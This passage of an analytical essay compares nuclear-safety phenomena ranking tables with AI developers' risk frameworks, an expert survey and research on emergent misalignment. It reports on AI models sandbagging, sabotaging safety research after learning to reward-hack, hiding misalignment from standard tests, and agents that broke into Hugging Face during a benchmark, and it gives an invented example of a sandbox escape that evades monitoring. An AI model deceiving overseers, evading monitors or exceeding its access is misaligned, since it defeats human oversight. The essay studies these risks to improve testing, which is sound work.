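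Both programmes tested short lengths of single rods, whereas a reactor rod is about four metres long and neighbouring rods limit how far it can swell. One of seven voters on the 2001 panel gave high importance to testing bundles of rods, and the recorded reasons include avoiding an unrealistic escape of fragments from the swollen region.

Bales and colleagues used the combined evidence to set a threshold for fine fragmentation, which occurs only in pellets with an average burnup above 55 GWd/t and only where the cladding has stretched by more than 3%. They apply the same limits to relocation along the rod and to dispersal. The limits are deliberately cautious. Analysts should start to consider these effects at that point, although large losses of fuel may not begin there.

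### Whether the panel ranked it too low

The panel listed both relocation and dispersal and recognised that engineers knew little about them. It is harder to say whether the panel underrated them, because that depends on the burnup and on which table one reads.

At 62 GWd/t, the medium and low votes on dispersal look defensible, although a rod with that average contains pellets above the threshold of 55 GWd/t, so the effect was partly within the range the panel considered. According to Bales and colleagues, NRC staff reviewed the newer evidence in 2015 and concluded that the existing limits needed no immediate action. The figure of merit also supported a low rank, because fuel that has already left a burst rod may do little to fragment the cladding, even if it obstructs core cooling.

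That defence does not cover relocation, which heats the cladding directly and so affects the quantities the panel used to judge importance. The low rank in the whole-plant table was probably a mistake, or at least poorly justified. Anyone reading only that table would have concluded that relocation could wait, even though the table for integral tests listed it as essential to look for.

The panel did less well when it extended its table to 75 GWd/t. No member voted that the importance of any relocation or dispersal item would change at the higher burnup. The panel warned that very little was known about fuel approaching 75 GWd/t and that its table applied most directly to 62 GWd/t. But the table shows "N" for "no" wherever nobody voted yes, so a reader can't tell whether members judged that nothing would change or lacked the evidence to decide.

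A related item, the release of fission gas during the accident, is the clearest candidate for having been underrated. Uranium atoms produce gas when they split, and much of it stays trapped in the pellet. In the fuel-rod table, all five voters ranked its release low in importance and called it known, and again nobody expected a change at 75 GWd/t. Later experiments showed that a rod segment with an average burnup of 70 GWd/t could release as much as 20% of its gas during a simulated accident. The extra pressure may change when the cladding swells and bursts. The panel had ranked the gas pressure at the *start* of the accident high, so it presumably expected the accident itself to add little to that pressure.

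This error was potentially more harmful than the low rank for relocation. If a panel ranks an item low in importance but unknown, anyone who reads both columns can still see the gap in knowledge. If the panel also ranks it as known, neither rank gives a reason to test it.

The procedure may have contributed, because the panel decided to rank each phenomenon separately even where one causes another, as in the chain of gas release, bursting, fragmentation, relocation and dispersal.

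### The second list

The exercise of 2023 and 2024 began with that chain. *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Tables on High Burnup Fuel Fragmentation, Relocation, Dispersal* (Palazov, Bolger and colleagues, 2024) ranks the phenomena involved and their consequences in design-basis accidents, which a plant's safety systems must be able to handle. The consequences needed attention because the staff had not specified in their 2021 letter how much escaped fuel would be acceptable. The report also covers fuel with more uranium-235 than plants now use.

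The report's eight authors include specialists from the Electric Power Research Institute, Oak Ridge National Laboratory and two universities. One of them, Wolfgang Wiesenack, was on the 2001 panel as the Halden project's member, so the two exercises are not fully independent.

The abstract of the 2024 report does not describe it as a revision of the 2001 table or mention any changed rank. Even if an item had moved from low to high, the change would be hard to interpret, because the 2001 panel asked what would fragment the cladding and the later one asked what matters once fuel fragments and escapes. A panel convened to study dispersal is also unlikely to call it unimportant. The scope clearly changed, from a few rows in a general table to a separate exercise.

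The new exercise began 17 years after IFA-650.4, as the industry was preparing to go beyond a burnup of 62 GWd/t, and the timing suggests that these plans prompted it. *Review of ECCS acceptance criteria and experimental basis* (2026) gives the industry's aim as about 75 GWd/t, with uranium enriched to 10%, and treats fragmentation, relocation and dispersal as a central safety question. The NRC had already published a review of more than 90 tests in 2012 and concluded that it could not rule out these effects in an accident.

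The NRC staff's 2015 conclusion was less likely to be misapplied after such a change than the 2001 ranks, because staff tied it to the existing fuel limits and to assumptions about how plants would use high-burnup fuel. They also warned that new designs or operating practices could make dispersal a safety concern. Anyone proposing a higher limit could therefore see that the conclusion no longer applied. A ranking table could make its limits equally clear by giving the tested range beside each rank and marking anything beyond it as unranked. In 2001 that would have left the column for 75 GWd/t mostly blank, which would have described the evidence more accurately than a column of "N"s.

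## How AI developers and expert panels now choose what to test

A ranking table can include entries other than physical phenomena. For example, *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Technique (PIRT) Exercise* (Coles, Short and colleagues, 2020) ranks the operating states of a plant during shutdown.

Searches of the preprint server arXiv and the web found no published ranking table for an AI system, though they could have missed one, and a developer could keep one private. Developers already choose what to test in other ways, and researchers have tried surveys and hazard analysis. These practices include some parts of a ranking table, such as a fixed scenario or a figure of merit, but they seldom rank importance and knowledge separately.

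### The capabilities OpenAI tracks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on severe risks from its most advanced models. Version 2, dated April 2025, sets five conditions that a risk must meet before OpenAI makes the capability behind it a "tracked category", which it measures for every major release:

| Condition | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path leads from the capability to severe harm |
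| Measurable | Tests of the capability closely track the potential for that harm |
| Severe | The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Net new | Nobody could do the same thing, at that scale or cost, with the tools available before frontier AI |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could stop it |

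Three areas met all five criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). For each, OpenAI writes a threat model describing how the harm could come about, and sets two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk, and "Critical" if it could create a new kind of threat. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known weapon, and Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

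The threat model corresponds to the accident scenario in a PIRT, and severe harm is the figure of merit. Nobody can run a test that counts deaths, so capability thresholds serve as a proxy for the harm, much as the first steam bubbles served as a proxy for damaged fuel at Savannah River.

OpenAI checks whether a risk meets each of its conditions, instead of ranking it for importance and knowledge. The condition that a risk be measurable has the opposite effect to a knowledge rank. A reactor panel gives an important but poorly understood phenomenon top priority for experiments, whereas a dangerous capability that nobody can yet measure does not meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking.

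OpenAI created a second list, the "research categories", partly for such cases. It has five entries: long-range autonomy, sandbagging (performing differently in tests than in real use), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological capabilities. OpenAI has committed to developing threat models and better measurements for them, which is roughly what a panel would recommend for items of high importance and low knowledge. However, OpenAI listed some entries because they are hard to measure and others because they could weaken the safeguards against tracked risks, and it does not say which to study first.

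The second list also includes dispositions. OpenAI defines sandbagging and undermining safeguards as an "ability and propensity", but defines the tracked categories by ability alone. Sandbagging could make test results understate the model's ability in all three tracked categories, so it arguably belongs at the top of any list of what to test. OpenAI plans to find ways of testing that overcome it, or else to assume a cautious upper bound for the model's true ability. This upper bound resembles the hand-estimated allowance for dissolved nitrogen in the CSAU study.

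The framework does record one important interaction. OpenAI notes under cybersecurity that a model with strong cyber skills and long-range autonomy might get past the sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and monitoring that constrain it. OpenAI might then be unable to track or reduce any of the other risks.

### What moved between the lists

Version 2 rearranged the earlier categories:

| Capability | Earlier treatment | Treatment in version 2 | OpenAI's main reason |
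|---|---|---|---|
| AI self-improvement | Part of "model autonomy" | Tracked | A distinct risk with its own tests |
| Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication | Part of "model autonomy" | Research | Threat models not yet mature enough |
| Nuclear and radiological | Tracked | Research | Physical barriers, and much of the evidence is classified |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Outside the framework | Does not fit the definition of severe harm |

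The nuclear entry shows how the measurability condition can move a risk down the list. OpenAI pointed to the difficulty of getting fissile material, which affects how likely the harm is. It also said that nobody could fully study weapons development outside a classified setting, which limits how well OpenAI can assess the risk. It did not claim that the potential harm was small. A table with two ranks would record these two reasons separately.

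OpenAI removed persuasion because of its figure of merit, thousands of deaths. It said that many of persuasion's risks needed societal solutions, and that it would handle them through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal. Whether they were right depends largely on whether thousands of deaths is the right measure, and no test of a model can settle that. The 2001 fuel panel had the same difficulty when it judged escaped fuel by whether the cladding would break.

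Fortune also quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who said the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. The framework's text is somewhat less permissive. If the original model stayed below the High threshold, a fine-tuned version ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have increased significantly. Adler's criticism is still reasonable, because a developer that doesn't test the fine-tuned model may have no reason to suspect an increase.

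The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that cybersecurity is the only tracked category that triggers safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions). A model could therefore reach High for self-improvement without triggering them. However, OpenAI lists a report on such safeguards as a potential response to long-range autonomy, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

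### Who decides, and what has changed since

In the 2007 exercise for a gas-cooled reactor, vendors could explain their designs but not vote, whereas OpenAI's procedure lets the developer decide. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, approves the threat models and recommends safeguards, and senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations. A board committee oversees these decisions, and outside experts may contribute evidence. How OpenAI now staffs this work is unclear from outside the company. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

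In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. That August, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI said it would revise the framework. Three searches found no published successor to version 2.

OpenAI's August announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), describes a change in priorities. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on their reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, because it considered these the riskiest activities. It had not monitored every other run in which a model used tools. For models above a certain capability, it now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools. Such monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches,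 so covering every run would have required more computing power. The old priorities amounted to an importance ranking of activities, and OpenAI decided after the incident that it had set the cutoff for monitoring too high.

OpenAI has since described its safeguards by stage, which is closer to how a reactor panel divides an accident. *Managing frontier AI risk* lists three stages: research, where the emphasis is on containing the model in a sandbox; internal use, with alignment tests and close monitoring; and public release, with protection against misuse and misalignment at scale. The division helps because a disposition that matters little in a sandbox may matter a great deal once a model has access to company systems.

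### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's policy began with thresholds too. The first version defined levels of capability and the protections each would require, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the protections in place in time. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, instead makes a safety roadmap and regular risk reports central. In version 3.2, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, authority to request an outside review of these reports and to approve the reviewers.

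Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, resembles a reactor panel's work more than a list of thresholds does. In the part on misalignment in high-stakes settings, Anthropic describes specific pathways to harm and then defends a series of claims about them. It considers what models can secretly do separately from what they tend to do, and known misalignment separately from undetected misalignment. It judges severe and pervasive undetected misalignment "very unlikely", citing its experience with earlier models, its study of deliberately adversarial training, how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests.

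Making a separate claim about the undetected case is an advantage over a ranking table, which has no row for anything the panel missed. Anthropic also argues that its threat modelling is sufficient, whereas the NRC did not claim that its table of chemical effects was. Anthropic names limitations, including that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

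However, the claims don't separate importance from knowledge. "Unlikely" can describe a risk that many tests have failed to find or one that few people have looked for, and readers have to work out which from the supporting arguments. A planner choosing the next experiment would want a second column showing how much each judgement could change with more evidence.

### Fifty-three experts and 105 research areas

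A survey can include people who don't work for AI developers. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to rate the whole field of technical AI safety and security. They invited 515 people and received ratings from 53, or about 10%. Of the 43 who described their background, 84% worked in machine learning or computer science, and only one worked mainly for a government. The NRC chose its sump panel so that no one discipline would dominate in this way.

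The list had 105 research areas in 20 categories. O'Brien and colleagues drew it mainly from an existing review of the field, revised it after consulting about 15 experts, and asked respondents to name anything missing. Respondents chose the categories they knew and used a five-point scale to say how far they agreed with two statements about each area:

- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems, and using the solutions, would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
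- **Tractability:** about $10 million more over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues cite the NRC's safety goals of 1986 as a precedent for defining importance by a numerical level of harm. They multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. These are some of the results:

| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise | Place |
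|---|---|---|---|---|
| How new capabilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 | 1 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 | 2 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 | 3 |
| Monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 | 4 |
| Access control and secure interfaces | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 | 44 |
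| Preventing a model from copying itself out | 4.00 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 11.00 | 58 |
| Theory of how training algorithms favour some solutions | 2.67 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 6.22 | 75 |
| Theory of the optimisation process in training | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 | 76 |

In the survey, practical evaluation and monitoring ranked well above theory. The third-ranked item included persuasion, which OpenAI dropped from its framework about six weeks after the survey closed. But respondents gave that item a single rating covering four subjects, so the results don't show how important they thought persuasion was.

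Tractability differs from a knowledge rank because it predicts what a given sum of money would achieve. Poor knowledge normally raises an important item's priority, but poor tractability lowers it. Access control would tie for third on importance alone, but it ranks 44th on promise. O'Brien and colleagues list such areas separately as candidates for larger, longer programmes.

The two invented phenomena from the earlier variance calculation show what goes wrong when the knowledge rank is missing. A had the higher sensitivity (100 K per unit against 40 K), but B added far more variance (1,600 K² against 100 K²). Suppose one experiment would remove all of A's uncertainty and another, at the same cost, would halve B's. Multiplying importance by tractability gives 100 × 1 = 100 for A and 40 × 0.5 = 20 for B, which ranks A first. But the experiment on A removes only 100 K² of variance, while the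 one on B removes 1,600 − 400 = 1,200 K². A funder therefore needs to judge importance, existing knowledge and tractability together. The 2008 fire panel came close to doing this, because it also considered how hard new data would be to get.

The survey also has no fixed scenario. Respondents rated research areas against every way that AI might cause severe harm, and each could have had a different one in mind. This suits a survey meant to guide funding for a whole field, but it makes the ratings hard to use for choosing tests of one system in one setting, where a capability may be harmless or decisive depending on what the system can access.

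The ranking omits 29 of the 105 areas because too few people rated them. These include every area in the categories for privacy, fairness, ethics and accountability. They also include tests of AI's ability to automate AI research, a capability that OpenAI tracks as one of its three main risks. O'Brien and colleagues list the omitted areas in an appendix, but someone who saw only the ranking could mistake their absence for a low rank.

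### Failures and chains of events

Engineers in other fields often start from what could go wrong rather than from what a system can do. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) applies a standard method of this kind, failure mode and effect analysis, to medical AI. Analysts map each step of a clinical process and list the ways it could fail. They give each failure a score for how often it occurs (*O*), how severe it is (*S*) and how hard it is to detect (*D*), and multiply them:

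risk priority number = *O* × *S* × *D*

Suppose software misses a tumour in a scan and no specialist reviews the image before treatment. With invented scores out of 10 of *O* = 3, *S* = 9 and *D* = 9, the product is 243. If a specialist checks every scan and *D* falls to 3, the product is 81. A failure that happens often but does little harm, with *O* = 9, *S* = 3 and *D* = 3, would also get 81, so a minor failure can have the same product as a dangerous one.

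Difficulty of detection resembles a knowledge rank, but it measures how hard a failure is to notice, not how well people understand it. A hospital may understand exactly why the software misses small tumours and still fail to notice when it misses one. Analysts who are unsure how robust the software is can assume that it isn't. This assumption, much like the pessimistic ones in Appendix K, is a reasonable way to protect patients, but it doesn't help analysts much in deciding which uncertainty to study.

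Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance of whole sequences of failures by following the links between events. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) adapts the method to AI in three parts. Assessors first sample the space of possible hazards, then trace causal chains forwards and backwards to estimate the risk, and record their uncertainty and reasoning throughout. A workbook guides them through the steps.

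The chains can capture combinations that a list treats as separate items. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI agent tries to leave its sandbox in one run out of 100, the sandbox fails to stop one attempt in 100, and the monitoring misses one escape in 10. If the two safeguards fail independently, an undetected escape happens in one run out of 100,000. If the skill that defeats the sandbox always defeats the monitoring too, it happens in one run out of 10,000. Testing the sandbox and the monitoring separately would not reveal whether their failures are linked, so measuring how often they fail together could change the estimate tenfold.

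A published worked example or workbook is not a record of use on a deployed system. Anthropic's risk report comes closer because it assesses particular pathways for real models, including Mythos 5. But Anthropic assessed its own products. A convincing check would compare such assessments with what the models later did.

### Whether the right order is enough

All these practices depend partly on forecasts, because developers have to prepare tests before a capability arrives. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI wrote in its framework that it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update the framework again before any model reached it. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the model Astra at Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI had announced two weeks earlier that it planned to revise the framework, but it appears not to have published a new version before then.

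A defender of ranking can reply that a table only has to put the items in the right order. OpenAI misjudged how soon it would need the next version, but cybersecurity was already one of its three tracked categories, and the tests and threshold it had ready helped it recognise what Astra could do. If experts expect every dangerous capability to take twice as long to arrive as it really does, they still rank the capabilities correctly and choose the right ones to test first.

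This reply works when the errors are similar across the list. If experts are right about biology but expect cyber skills to take twice as long to emerge as they do, the order may change. A developer also can't work out from the order when to have safeguards ready. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards that a Critical model would need, and it required further development to halt until it had.

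A small panel can't reliably rank items whose scores are close. In the survey, second and third place are only 0.03 points apart. If one of the three people who rated the importance of weapons tests had scored them a point lower, those tests would have dropped from second place to fifth. The raters also differ between areas, so a high score may partly reflect who chose to answer. O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether respondents favoured their own fields, because the survey was anonymous.

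Suppose that four people rate each area, and that individual ratings scatter around the true average with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. By a rough calculation, such a survey will correctly rank two areas whose true averages differ by a quarter of a point only about two times in three. If the difference is two points, it will almost always rank them correctly. The survey is therefore stronger evidence for funding tests for weapons risks before optimisation theory than for funding them before tests for deception. These ratings may not support a finer scale than high, medium and low.

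Even that holds only if the raters broadly agree. Twelve people rated the importance of designing verifiable AI architectures at an average of 3.9 on a five-point scale, but the standard deviation was about 1.6 points. Some evidently thought the work essential and others nearly useless. A funder would learn more from their reasons than from the average.

The ranking also covers only what was on the list when people rated it. The survey closed in March 2025, and by May, O'Brien and colleagues had pointed to new challenges from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One respondent thought researchers could probably detect hidden capabilities they already suspected, but would find it much harder to identify ones nobody expected.

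## Emergent misalignment: an AI behaviour found while testing for something else

In February 2025, a month before the survey of research areas closed, Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and his colleagues reported a disposition that nobody seems to have listed beforehand. They had trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security holes, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what to do when bored. They found this effect while testing something else and called it emergent misalignment.

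### A narrow task with broad effects

Developers first train a language model on an enormous collection of text. They can then fine-tune it, which means training it further, for much less time and on a far smaller dataset. People generally expect fine-tuning to change how the model does one task and little else.

Owain Evans, who directs Truthful AI and was the paper's last author, described the experiment on the podcast AXRP (2025). The dataset had 6,000 examples. In each one, a user who seemed to be a novice asked for code, for instance to copy a file, and the reply contained a security vulnerability without warning the user about it. The researchers trained GPT-4o on one pass through this data, then asked it neutral, open-ended questions. It sometimes recommended a large dose of sleeping pills for boredom, or chose leading Nazis as dinner guests. At other times it answered the same questions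 in its normal, friendly way.

About 20% of answers to eight questions were misaligned, but Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the team had picked those questions afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. The fairer estimate is about 6%, the rate on 48 questions fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o gave practically no misaligned answers in thousands of samples.

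The team also fine-tuned GPT-4o on other datasets to find out what caused the effect:

| Training examples | Misaligned answers to neutral questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no warning | About 20% on the eight selected questions |
| Secure code in reply to almost identical requests | None, or 1 to 2% at most |
| Insecure code that the user asks for, such as for a security class | Almost none |
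| Compliance with harmful requests (jailbreaking) | Very few |

The comparison with requested insecure code is the most informative, because only the reason for writing the code changes. It suggests that the harm came from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

The rate of misaligned answers varied by model. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports a lower rate in the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo and no misaligned answers from GPT-4o mini unless the prompt asked for code. Some open models also gave misaligned answers, and GPT-4.1, a newer model, gave them much more often than GPT-4o.

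### An accident during a study of self-knowledge

The team had been studying whether models can describe behaviour they have learned. A model they had trained to take risks called itself "risk-seeking", although its training data never used the word "risk". The team meant insecure code to be another example. The model trained on it rated the security of its own code at 15 out of 100, which was reasonable, and then rated its own alignment at 40.

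Betley wondered whether the model was really misaligned, since the word usually means more than writing bad code. According to Quanta Magazine, his wife, the computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley, suggested asking it for a napalm recipe, and the model refused. It gave malicious answers only when the researchers tried more innocuous questions. Evans suspected at first that fine-tuning had simply broken the model. But its score on a broad test of knowledge had dropped only slightly, and the comparison models did not behave the same way.

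The effect was easy to detect once someone had thought of the test. If 6% of answers are misaligned and the answers are independent, a sample of 50 has a 95% chance (1 − 0.94⁵⁰) of containing at least one. Evans doesn't think the discovery was especially hard, and says the original GPT-4 might already have shown the effect.

Before publishing, the team asked AI researchers, including safety researchers, to predict the result, and Evans says they did not. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, he calls this "a little survey" and says the team did not tell respondents it had a surprising result. He also knows of no theory that had predicted the effect. Neither interview gives the number of respondents, the material they saw or their scores, so it is unclear what share of experts missed the effect or how confident they were. A panel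 member drawing up a list has a harder task than the respondents, because they must think of the experiment as well as predict its result.

### What changes inside the model

Evans's tentative explanation is that fine-tuning changes the character the model plays. A well-behaved assistant would rarely give a novice unsafe code without a warning, so training has to make that reply more likely, and it can do so by making the assistant more malicious in general. Every example in the dataset is bad, so nothing in the training counteracts this.

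Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reported evidence for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many distinct features, to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Fine-tuning on bad advice in eight subjects, including health and car maintenance, had the same broad effect, as did reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers.

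Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for such a structure in an open model with 14 billion parameters before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking the structure throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while blocking a random structure of the same size changed nothing. This result alone is ambiguous, because the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so it may have had nothing to generalise. Nadaf also added the structure to the original model without fine-tuning it, and up to 45.4% of its answers became misaligned, which is better evidence that the structure itself matters.

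Researchers still disagree about what causes emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists two rival accounts. One attributes the behaviour to the intent or context that the data implies, and the other to the training process itself. Each account is based on different models, data and code, so nobody can yet test them directly against each other.

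### Cheating in training and other routes

The insecure code dataset was artificial, so it was unclear whether ordinary training would have the same effect. Evans told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic tested this with reward hacking, or getting a high score on a task without really doing it. Its researchers gave a Claude model something close to their standard coding training, but included tasks on which it could cheat. As the model learned to cheat, it also developed bad behaviours unrelated to coding. When the researchers used it to help with safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work.

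Wang and colleagues found a narrower effect. Their model, which had learned to cheat on real coding problems, scored 0% on their main misalignment test but became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight. A developer who ran only the main test would have missed both changes.

Both companies also found unplanned misalignment in "helpful-only" models, which are meant to answer every request. Developers use these models to measure dangerous capabilities. Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o sometimes recommended suicide to users who had not mentioned it. Evans says that Anthropic's helpful-only models had some malicious tendencies the company did not know about.

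### Replications that narrowed the claim

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure and secure code, twice each with different random seeds. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned after training on insecure code both times. Three others did so once. Both consistent models were very large, which fits the earlier hint that size matters, so someone who had tried the experiment on a single small model could easily have found nothing.

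The difference between requested and unrequested insecure code has not been replicated in every study either. In Nadaf's runs, models trained on unrequested insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the "educational" version did so 4.5 to 8.0% of the time. Nadaf found the expected difference in the first step of training, but not in the finished models' answers.

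In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) questioned how easily good data reverses the effect. They trained one model alternately on bad and good financial advice. About 40 good examples seemed to cure the model, and further training on bad advice did not bring the misalignment back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the apparent rapid cure largely disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again.

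### Remedies that hide the problem

Early results on mitigation were encouraging. Wang and colleagues reduced the misalignment score of a GPT-4o model from 17.7% to 0.1% with only 120 examples of secure code. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, although it was unrelated to the original training.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, then showed that a model could pass the usual tests and still be misaligned in settings that resembled its training. They trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, the model gave misaligned answers to plain questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when instructed to write its answer as a Python string. A tester who sampled 50 answers to plain questions would have had at most an 18% chance of seeing a misaligned one.

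This conditional effect remained after further training on up to 10,000 harmless conversations, and also when the model was told during training that the bad behaviour was acceptable. GPT-4.1 trained on the "educational" dataset also became misaligned when a prompt mentioned educational purposes. The educational dataset, the most informative of the original comparisons, had therefore removed the effect only for the questions that the team asked.

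Schreiber and Goldstein propose stopping training early. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, they found a point at which the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task and showed no significant misalignment. They conclude that the effect arises late, from overtraining. In an April 2025 talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans reports instead that the insecure-code and secure-code models began to diverge very early.

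Both could be right, because Evans's team tracked the probability of misaligned text, which can shift before sampled answers visibly change, while Schreiber and Goldstein looked for a significant difference in scored answers. If so, stopping training early may leave a small effect in place. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that one of their early-stopped models did about as badly as the fully trained model under adversarial prompts.

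An attempt to prevent emergent misalignment by changing models' initial training failed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes four models whose initial training differed in ways meant to affect their alignment. All four, including those that had behaved best before fine-tuning, became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets.

### The knowledge rank it would merit now

Emergent misalignment would now count as partially known on the scale that the Fukushima engineers used. Researchers can produce it on demand and suppress it in several ways. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict its alignment scores afterwards.

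A developer with a new model and a new dataset can't be confident whether misalignment will appear, or whether a clean test result means it is absent. Most of the experiments also used models from 2024 and 2025 and datasets designed to be harmful. These limits should be listed next to the rank, as they should have been for the fuel panel's ranks for 75 GWd/t.

A panel that met in the summer of 2025 might have been more confident. With a plausible mechanism and a fix that took 120 examples, it could have defended ranking the effect as known and low in importance, the same ranks the 2001 fuel panel gave fission gas. Readers of that ranking would have had no reason to run the tests that later exposed conditional misalignment.

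### Whether it was already on the list

A critic could object that the phenomenon was never missing, because safety researchers had written for years about goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the one its designers intended. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an agent that had learned a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Emergent misalignment fits a broad version of this idea, because the model learned something more general than the task.

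The fit is fairly loose. In the video game, reaching the coin and reaching the end had been the same thing during training, and the surprise was which of them the agent had learned to pursue. The insecure code was already bad behaviour, but it spread surprisingly far. Even a panel that accepted the broad heading would have had no particular reason to train a model on bad code and then ask it about dinner guests. Similarly, the fire panel's entry for the energy of an arc covered aluminium but did not call for a comparison with copper.

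A narrower heading could have been worse, because a relevant row and a sensible test could still have given a falsely reassuring result. Domingues and colleagues cite work from 2023 showing that fine-tuning, sometimes even on harmless data, can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A panel could have listed this effect and tested for it by asking the model for dangerous help. But the insecure-code model mostly refused such requests, including the one for napalm. Rao and colleagues also saw no strong signal when they tried StrongREJECT, a standard test of this kind.

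These four possible entries show how much depends on the wording:

| Entry in the table | Test it suggests | Likely result for the original insecure-code model |
|---|---|---|
| Training generalises in unintended ways | None in particular | No result |
| Fine-tuning weakens refusals | Ask for dangerous help | Mostly refusals |
| Training on one bad behaviour causes unrelated ones | Ask neutral questions on other subjects, before and after training | About 6% misaligned answers |
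| Insecure code makes a model admire dictators | Ask about historical figures | Effect found, but dangerous advice and deception missed |

The third entry works best because it names a change in training and a place to look for its effects, without specifying what those effects will be. The LessWrong post *we need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* makes a related distinction, reserving "emergent misalignment" for a shift in the model's "personality" and excluding cases where the model has only learned its narrow task or overfitted to it. If a panel put all these cases in one row, it could mistake a model that writes bad code everywhere for one that wishes people harm.

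Dividing further has benefits and drawbacks. Domingues and colleagues test eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, and find that models with similar overall rates can differ widely in what they do wrong. But their 13 datasets, eight models and eight behaviours make up to 832 combinations, too many rows for any panel to rank. As at Savannah River, an important effect might also look minor if split into enough parts. A panel could instead rank the third entry as a whole and use the eight behaviours as a checklist for the test.

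Even the third entry would not have led a tester to put the neutral questions in the format of the training data. The first experiments contained a clue, since GPT-4o mini was misaligned only when the prompt asked for code. A panel could have added a row for this effect in 2025, but only because someone had already run the experiment.

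## A trial table for the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on a cybersecurity benchmark, and they broke in while trying to pass it. OpenAI and outside investigators published detailed accounts in August, which give enough evidence to try out a ranking table. The ranks below are one author's illustration, and a real panel might well rank the same items differently.

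### The precedent of Fukushima

Japanese engineers have already ranked the phenomena of a past accident, in *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Tables (PIRT) for Fukushima-daiichi Accident*. They used different figures of merit for each of the four time phases at unit 3. Before the fuel failed, they judged a phenomenon's importance mainly by its effect on the highest cladding temperature. While the core melted, they used the core's average temperature. After molten fuel reached the bottom of the reactor vessel, they used the highest temperatures of the vessel and the melt. After the melt broke through the vessel, they used the highest pressure and temperature in the containment.

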